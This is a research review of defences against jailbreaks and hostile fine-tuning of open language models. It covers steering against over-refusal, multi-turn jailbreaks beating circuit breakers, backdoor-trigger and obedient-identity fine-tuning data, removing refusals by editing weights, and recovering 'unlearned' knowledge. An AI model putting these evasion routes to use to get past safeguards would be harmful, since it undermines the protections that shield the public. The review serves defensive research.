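Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering changes only the behaviour it is meant to change, a property they call specificity. Their main case was over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered models to answer more of these requests and measured three kinds of specificity:

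- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, which they tested with MMLU and GSM8K.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays as it should be. Here the model should still refuse plainly harmful requests.
- Robustness specificity means that this related behaviour also survives a change of conditions. Here the model should still refuse when a jailbreak comes before the harmful request.

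The comparison covered five steering methods. Four add a vector to the activations: a difference of means, the weights of a linear classifier, a vector trained directly to make the desired answers likely, and a vector trained on a mixture of the previous two objectives. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for false refusals, removes part of what it shares with true refusals, and deletes the remaining direction from the activations.

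Goyal and Daumé also tried to preserve refusals of harmful requests. For the first four methods, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of desired behaviour. They chose the steering strength that best balanced answering harmless requests with refusing harmful ones.

The table gives the value before steering, followed by the range across the five methods. The safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, so higher is better.

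| Model | Harmless-sounding requests answered | Safety score, plain harmful requests | Safety score, harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 88–94% | 0.97 → 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 → 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 88–94% | 0.88 → 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 → 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 84–100% | 0.95 → 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 → 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72–81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44–0.50 |

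The vectors left general abilities mostly intact. The main exception was the directly trained vector in Qwen, which lowered MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Safety scores on plain harmful requests also changed little in most cases, although the classifier's vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.10 and three methods lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.07 or 0.08. With jailbreaks, the score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by as much as 0.30, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the drop for most of these vectors.

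Leaving out the examples of true refusals gave similar results, so including them had not protected against jailbreaks. Often, the methods that reduced over-refusal the most also weakened robustness the most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's vector had the largest effect on both.

To explain the drop, Goyal and Daumé plotted the two main directions of Qwen's activations at one layer. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer requests in that region therefore also makes it more likely to answer jailbroken ones. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above 2, and steering lowers the score by 0.5. A plain harmful request drops from 5 to 4.5 and the model still refuses, but a jailbroken one drops from 2.2 to 1.7 and the model answers.

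The same pattern appeared in a second case, unrelated to refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models still answered well without a text. But when the text was on a related topic and didn't contain the answer (for example, it gave the winner of the 1996 basketball championship when the question was about 1994), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%.

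These experiments bear only indirectly on limits meant to make a model safer. The steering in the main case deliberately weakened refusal, so some jailbreaks predictably became easier, and a floor that strengthens refusal could make them harder. The experiments also used a fixed set of 25 jailbreak prompts applied to 100 requests, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. Still, they show that good behaviour on plain harmful requests doesn't predict behaviour on disguised ones, and this applies to safety limits too. A limit based on the same activations may also fail to detect a disguised request.

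### Results by strength of attack

Activation capping has faced only the weakest kind of test, a fixed set of attack prompts. Lu and colleagues measured their reduction of nearly 60% on persona jailbreaks, which capping should be best at stopping because its axis measures distance from the default persona. That test doesn't measure how well capping works against attacks that leave the model in its usual role. The main experiments include no adaptive attack on the capped models, and no independent test of capping appears to have been published.

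The evidence for other run-time defences is similar. The method in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) bypasses layers whose activations resemble those of known jailbreaks. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. The test counted disrupted output as a success, so some of the 78 answers may have been nonsense instead of refusals. Attacks that spread their influence over several layers may escape the defence, according to the paper.

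Chen and colleagues tested the Safety Polytope against a wider range of attacks, including several that optimise a string of text, but they don't report tailoring any of them to the polytope. Their results for other defences suggest that tailoring matters. The table gives the success rate of Adaptive Attack, the most successful attack on the undefended models.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
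|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Polytope, correcting activations | 2% | 14% | 100% |
| Ordinary neural network, correcting activations | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 2% | 90% | 100% |
| Checking the response | 0% | 97% | 100% |

On Llama-2, a reminder in the prompt worked as well as the polytope. This suggests that the attack used prompts that suited the original model and stopped working after almost any disturbance, instead of searching for prompts that beat each defence. The neural network's results also suggest this, since it stopped Adaptive Attack completely on Llama-2 but hardly reduced the success of GCG. The Ministral results are better evidence for correcting activations, because the two prompt-level defences failed there. But the polytope did only slightly better than the network, and neither helped Qwen2.

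Circuit breakers, which use training to push harmful activations away from their original directions, have faced the strongest attacks. Their developers reported that single-turn attacks the model hadn't seen in training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft independently tested the released Llama-3-8B version. They found that 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than against the original model. A language model scored these attacks, and its judgments didn't always match the researchers' own definition of success, so the exact figure is uncertain.

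Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined five successful conversations that they had checked by hand. They trained a classifier on activations from single-turn examples, and it distinguished harmful from harmless text with 99.9% accuracy. Yet it labelled most of the tokens in the harmful answers as harmless when the whole conversation preceded them. When the same answer followed a direct request instead, the model's activations moved back towards those of the harmful examples. A limit fitted to single-turn examples could therefore miss harmful text in one context that it would catch in another, even if it were highly accurate on those examples.

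The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also included circuit breakers. Circuit breakers have worse results than capping partly because other groups could download the trained models and have spent two years attacking them, so the results don't show that capping is more robust.

### Whether limits raise the cost of an attack

Defenders can argue that a limit is useful even if some attacks get past it. It may stop people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, make attacks harder for skilled attackers, and work alongside other safeguards. Chen and colleagues present the polytope as a complement to safety training, not a replacement.

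Activation limits offer less protection when an attacker can make many attempts. At the success rates reported for persona jailbreaks, an attacker would need 1.1 to 1.5 independent attempts on average without capping and about 2.8 to 3.8 with it. Even with capping, an attacker who tried ten times would have at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a program could make those attempts in minutes. Capping would help more if the provider also watched for repeated attempts and suspended the account.

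An attacker can also choose the method that takes the least effort. A single-turn attack with a 3.8% success rate would take about 26 attempts on average, while a multi-turn attack with a 54% rate takes fewer than two, though each attempt takes several messages. A limit that makes single-turn attacks much harder hinders an attacker only until they switch to longer conversations.

Still, adaptive tests don't show that a defence is easy to break. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources and say they aren't studying how hard each defence is to break. They describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and often less effective than skilled people. They also argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. That standard is reasonable for the most dangerous information, where one successful attack may be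 enough. A provider that mainly wants fewer harmful answers across millions of ordinary conversations could reasonably accept a weaker standard.

Combining several layers of defense helps more when they fail on different prompts. Suppose a cap lets 40% of jailbreaks through and a text classifier lets 10% through. If the failures are independent, only 4% get past both. If every prompt that gets past the classifier also gets past the cap, 10% succeed and the cap has added nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that get past both. The conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied give some reason to doubt that a cap and a classifier fail on different prompts, even though one checks activations and the other checks text. Each request in those conversations looked innocent in both.

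Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, so their results don't show how well combinations work. The other defences in a combination can also be weak. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the best attack tested got past the deployed classifier for three of Anthropic's frontier models 92% to 100% of the time. This makes an additional safeguard more desirable, but it doesn't show that an activation limit would have stopped those attacks.

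*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) proposes a detector that compares activations with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. It flags prompts whose overall pattern matches neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. To evade it, an attacker would have to make the pattern look normal at all these points at once, which should be harder than evading a check at one layer.

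Each additional layer also adds false alarms. The defence in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same rates would mean about 75 spoiled harmless answers for each jailbreak stopped. A small correction that barely changes harmless answers would be easier to justify.

Researchers could directly measure whether activation limits make attacks harder. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* introduces a score that gives, for each attack budget, the highest estimated probability of a harmful continuation from any prompt found so far. Plotting this score for the same model with and without a cap would show how much larger the attack budget must be to reach a given level of risk. No such comparison appears to exist yet for activation capping or the Safety Polytope.

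## Whether weight restrictions hold against hostile fine-tuning

Hostile fine-tuning has to work only once, because it produces a copy of the model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak in every conversation. Whether a weight restriction can prevent this depends on who runs the training. A provider can project or penalise every update, but anyone who holds public weights can skip that step, so a restriction on public weights has an effect only if it is built into the weights themselves.

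### A provider facing 300 harmful examples

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, compared defences that a provider could use. They fine-tuned five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for 20 epochs on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, taken from a standard collection called HEx-PHI. Their own method, adaptive regularisation, minimises

α × L_task + β × KL,

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The two factors change from batch to batch:

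β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)·s, and α = 1 − β.

The number s runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how harmful the batch is. One version computes it with a linear probe on the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model answers. The other uses gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to rate the answers. The model trains almost normally on a batch that looks harmless, but training on one that looks harmful mostly pulls it back towards its original behaviour.

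Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time, and the customer's data contain that answer. Suppose also that β can range from 0.1 to 0.9 and that an answer is either harmful or not. Training then settles where the two terms balance, which gives the harmful answer a probability of about 6% if the estimated harm s is 1, about 28% if s is 0.5, and about 99% if s is 0. The penalty therefore protects the model only to the extent that this estimate is accurate.

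The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI. Before fine-tuning, Vaccine trains the model to tolerate small disturbances in its activations. Lisa alternates between safety training and the customer's task, and Antidote repairs the model after fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning uses a constraint of fixed strength.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote | Constrained | Adaptive |
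|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 89.2% | 65.1% | 62.4% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 86.3% | 69.0% | 61.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 87.9% | 67.3% | 58.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 89.2% | 63.2% | 61.5% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 89.3% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

The fixed constraint achieved most of the reduction in harmfulness, although Goel and colleagues describe it as only partial protection. Making its strength adaptive helped the two Qwen models by 5 to 8 points but did not help Llama-3.2-3B. The protection also extended to other requests. Across five test sets, four of which were not used in training, the average harmful score was 0.63 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.09 with the fixed constraint and 0.07 with the adaptive one.

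Wholly harmful data contain nothing worth learning, though, so the provider could get the same protection by rejecting the job.

### Data that hide their purpose

A careful attacker would send data that look harmless, or mostly harmless. Goel and colleagues tried two such attacks. The first used 100 examples to teach the model that it is an agent that always obeys. Such data need not contain any harmful answers, which leaves a detector little to find. The second used 300 examples. Half paired harmful requests with refusals, and the other half added a secret trigger phrase to harmful requests and paired them with harmful answers. Each cell of the table lists the attack success rates after ordinary, constrained and adaptive fine-tuning, in that order.

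| Model | Obedient identity | Secret trigger, with the trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 18.0%, 12.0%, 8.0% | 10.0%, 9.3%, 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7%, 2.7%, 0.8% | 91.7%, 21.0%, 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3%, 1.0%, 3.5% | 94.7%, 42.3%, 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8%, 20.2%, 16.0% | 93.3%, 46.0%, 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.7%, 16.5%, 15.8% | 90.3%, 44.3%, 18.0% |

The adaptive penalty worked best against the trigger, probably because the requests are still openly harmful and the detector recognises them whether or not a strange phrase follows. It helped the Qwen models much less against the obedient identity. For Qwen2.5-7B, it prevented only about a third of the increase from the starting value of 3.4%.

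Keeping a model close to its original behaviour also preserves its original faults. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 17% of harmful requests that did not contain the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on the trigger data lowered this to 3%, because half of the examples were refusals, but adaptive fine-tuning lowered it only to 12%.

Attackers have stronger methods than a made-up identity. *TamperBench* cites earlier work in which crafted training data passed a provider's content checks and still made the model harmful. A penalty that depends on how harmful each batch looks has the same weakness. A limit on the weights alone, such as a certified box, avoids it by treating all data alike, but therefore restricts honest customers as tightly as dishonest ones.

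Fine-tuning can do damage even when only a small share of the data is harmful. In one experiment, *TamperBench* limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that were 2% harmful, though the attacker could choose the best training settings from 40 trials. Harmfulness was measured with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is. Scores still reached 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Booster, which prepares a model in advance to respond less to harmful updates, cut Qwen3-8B's score to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it against this attack. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

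### Small changes can be enough

In AsFT's measurements, Llama-2 stopped being safe after a change of about 1% in the harmful direction, so an update too small to teach the model much may still be large enough to make it dangerous.

A harmful change can also involve very few weights. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, who planted a hidden harmful behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter agent by changing ten neurons. At the usual size for such a model, ten neurons hold about 120,000 weights, or 0.0015% of the total. He edited the weights directly, which a customer who only submits data can't do, but his demonstration shows that freezing nearly all of a model doesn't make the remaining weights harmless.

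### Many harmless updates in a row

Customers often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the losses in safety can add up even without an attack. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 ordinary examples for each. They measured safety with a score out of 100 that averages refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. After the three rounds, the score had fallen from 91.4 to 43.6, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct it fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

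Their method first looks for directions in the LoRA weights that matter for safety. For each of 500 safety examples, it computes the gradient g of the log-probability of the safe answer, and it averages the matrices ggᵀ. This average estimates the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the safe answers' probabilities are to a change in each direction. The leading eigenvectors that together cover 90% of the total form the protected subspace. The method then removes most or all of the task gradient's component in that subspace. After each round, it computes new directions and merges them with the old ones.

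The protected subspace is small. A rank-16 LoRA adapter on a square matrix of width 4,096 has 131,072 trainable numbers, and 500 gradients can span at most 500 directions, or 0.4% of that total. This helps to explain why the customer's task hardly suffers, but training could still weaken refusals indirectly in many ways. Guo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. They also test 200 harmful prompts after every round. If the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5% of its original value, they train the model for another 200 steps on data that includes safety examples. This happened three times in 15 rounds.

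| Method, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety after three rounds | Average score on the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA after each round | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety data mixed into each round | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad (removes gradients that conflict with safety) | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Mixing some safety data into the training data outperformed Safe LoRA on both measures, on Mistral as well. A provider who runs the training can always add safety data, so a weight restriction should outperform this method to justify its extra complexity.

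The choice of which earlier model to compare against matters more over repeated rounds of fine-tuning than in a single round. If each round may lose 5% of the previous model's refusals, ten rounds can leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original rate. SafeAnchor's test rules out this cumulative loss for the prompts it uses because it compares every model with the original, but its penalty compares each model only with the one before, so it could miss slow drift. Three rounds are also too few to tell whether the protected subspace stays small enough to leave room for learning, or loses old directions as new ones are added. Guo and colleagues used harmless data throughout, and an attacker who spread small amounts of harmful material over many rounds would be a harder test.

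### Training models to resist tampering

None of this helps once the weights are public. What remains is to choose starting weights that are hard to push towards harm. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known method, TAR. It searches for weights θ that minimise

L_retain(θ) + λ × the average over attacks a of L_safe(a(θ)).

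Here a(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, L_safe measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and L_retain keeps ordinary abilities intact. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful it has become, adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and then repeats the process with another attack. Ordinary safety training optimizes only the model's current safety, without simulating later attacks.

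Tamirisa and colleagues reported that models trained in this way withstood up to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards had failed quickly. The result attracted attention because it seemed to let developers release capable models openly with their safeguards intact.

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which retested TAR and RepNoise, a related method meant to scramble a model's harmful representations. Safeguards that had appeared durable proved weak after small changes to the attack or the evaluation, in some cases just a different random seed. The researchers concluded that such safeguards are very hard to evaluate and easy for developers and readers to overrate, and that claims about them should be limited to narrow, well-defined threats that have been tested thoroughly. They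 did not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible.

The number of fine-tuning steps a model resists is a poor measure of durability because it depends on the attacker's learning rate. Suppose the loss on harmful text is almost flat around the released weights, with a slope of 0.001, and drops steeply one unit away. At a learning rate of 0.1, each plain gradient step covers 0.0001 units, so the attacker needs 10,000 steps to reach the drop. At a learning rate of 10, the attacker needs only 100. A claim that a model resists 5,000 steps therefore means little unless the attacker was free to choose the training settings.

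A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, quoted in *TamperBench*, found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

### A common test for 21 models

*TamperBench* was meant to settle the arguments over settings. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, running 40 trials of the training settings for each pairing of attack and model. For each pairing, it kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This limit matters because an attack can raise the harmfulness score by wrecking the model. Without it, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, which would leave it of little use to a criminal.

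All 21 models failed, with worst scores on StrongREJECT above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The various kinds of harmful weight training gave similar average scores, from 0.76 to 0.84, so a defence that stops one would leave the attacker plenty of others. Larger models did no better in a smaller trial, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 with 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

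Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released, including one with circuit breakers and one with TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the clearest gain of the five. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Only 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. An attacker would have little reason to start from such a model when the undefended one is free to download.

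A model defended with CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, kept its abilities but still reached a score of 0.87 under malicious tampering, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.88. After harmless fine-tuning, its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Defences of this kind may keep honest users from damaging a model by accident, even though they don't stop deliberate tampering.

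The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Tuning two of the defences against a particular attack helped only when the attack was weak. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

A provider benefits if safety sits in a separate part of the model, because it can protect that part and let customers train the rest. In an open model, however, an attacker would want to find and delete that part, as Wei and colleagues did when they ended Llama 2's refusals by zeroing fewer than 3% of its weights. An open model's refusals would be safer if they depended on the same weights as its useful abilities, so that removing the refusals also damaged the abilities. TAR's large loss of ability suggests that current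 methods damage a model's abilities without making its refusals depend on them.

### Knowledge that is hidden rather than removed

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. If it works, an attacker who trains away the model's refusals will still get no dangerous answers.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. As part of Anthropic's Fellows programme, they tested public models that other researchers had trained to forget how to carry out cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) gives the main figures. The 23 models seemed to have forgotten, because their accuracy on 1,987 multiple-choice questions fell towards the level of guessing.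 Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers, instead of asking it to pick a letter. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the original model had got right.

They found two mechanisms that suppress answers. In the methods that did best on the ordinary test, a few neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before, and the resulting noise obscures the answer. In others, including TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese report on the same study, adds that restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers in several models. According to Infobae, restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no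 effect.

The first mechanism closely resembles an activation limit built into the weights, because it detects a subject and interferes with the computation. It remains in the model when someone downloads it. But it is a small addition to a model that still contains the knowledge, so whoever has the weights can remove it.

The finding is limited because the study didn't measure whether models could help someone carry out an attack, which is very different from ranking a correct answer first. The study also didn't cover Anthropic's commercial models, and nine of the 23 models did not meet the threshold for retained knowledge.

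In a 2024 experiment described by 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, study the same problem in two-layer networks, which are simple enough for researchers to read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changing the questions and using strategic prompts revealed knowledge that standard tests had suggested was gone, which an attacker could do without access to the weights.

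Facts may be difficult to remove because of how models store them. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. Deleting the fact thoroughly would then damage those concepts too. A method that really erased the knowledge might score worse on current tests, which reward a model for forgetting one subject while keeping all closely related knowledge.

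### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

The main alternative to all these restrictions is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood.

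*TamperBench* removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning on only 64 examples. If the model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, the attacker has to supply it, which takes much more data, and data on the most dangerous subjects may be hard to get. The two data budgets aren't directly comparable, because *TamperBench* didn't test filtered models, but the difference is very large.

Filtering also has gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Filtering also can't prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as threatening messages or persuasive fraud, because general writing ability is enough to produce them. And a developer has to decide what to leave out before training begins, and mistakes are expensive to correct afterward.

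Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an experiment from August 2025 that filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Anthropic has also worked on a possible middle way. A method from December 2025 confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of the model's parameters, so the developer can remove it after training. Another, from July 2026, puts knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses into modules that a developer can switch on or off.

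These methods create the separation that sceptics failed to find in finished models. They would suit a company that wants to give vetted researchers the full model and everyone else a reduced one. For a public release, the company would have to delete the module rather than just switch it off, since users could switch it back on. It would also have to show that none of the module's knowledge had leaked into the remaining weights.

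### When a weight restriction can be expected to hold

A provider's restriction can be expected to hold if it applies to the final weights that customers use. Projecting gradients doesn't ensure this when the optimiser rescales them afterwards, as AdamW does in SafeAnchor, so the provider should also check the finished weights. It should measure every change from the original model, even after many rounds of fine-tuning. The allowed region must exclude small harmful weight changes as well as large ones, and the provider needs either a certificate or a deliberate search for the worst direction to establish that it does. If the restriction's strength depends on recognising harmful data, the provider should add a second limit that works even when harmful data goes unrecognised.

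Even then, the restriction protects only against the harms covered by its safety test. Training can also bypass the restriction, as seems to have happened when Wei and colleagues froze weights, so the provider has to test the resulting model, including on disguised requests.

Restricting public weights is useful only if removing the restriction takes more effort than the attacker's next-best option. A safeguard that takes 10,000 steps to remove achieves little if a similar model without one is available for free. The safeguard also has to last, because a developer can't recall downloaded weights, and attacks and computing power improve. A claim of durability should therefore be based on tests by a team that didn't build the defence, in which attackers choose their own training settings, and it should state how much data and computation they had. By that standard, no published method of keeping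 refusals in an open model has held up against a determined attacker. For dangerous knowledge, filtering the training data has the best evidence of durability, but only up to the amount of fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues tested, and only if nobody gives the model the missing information.
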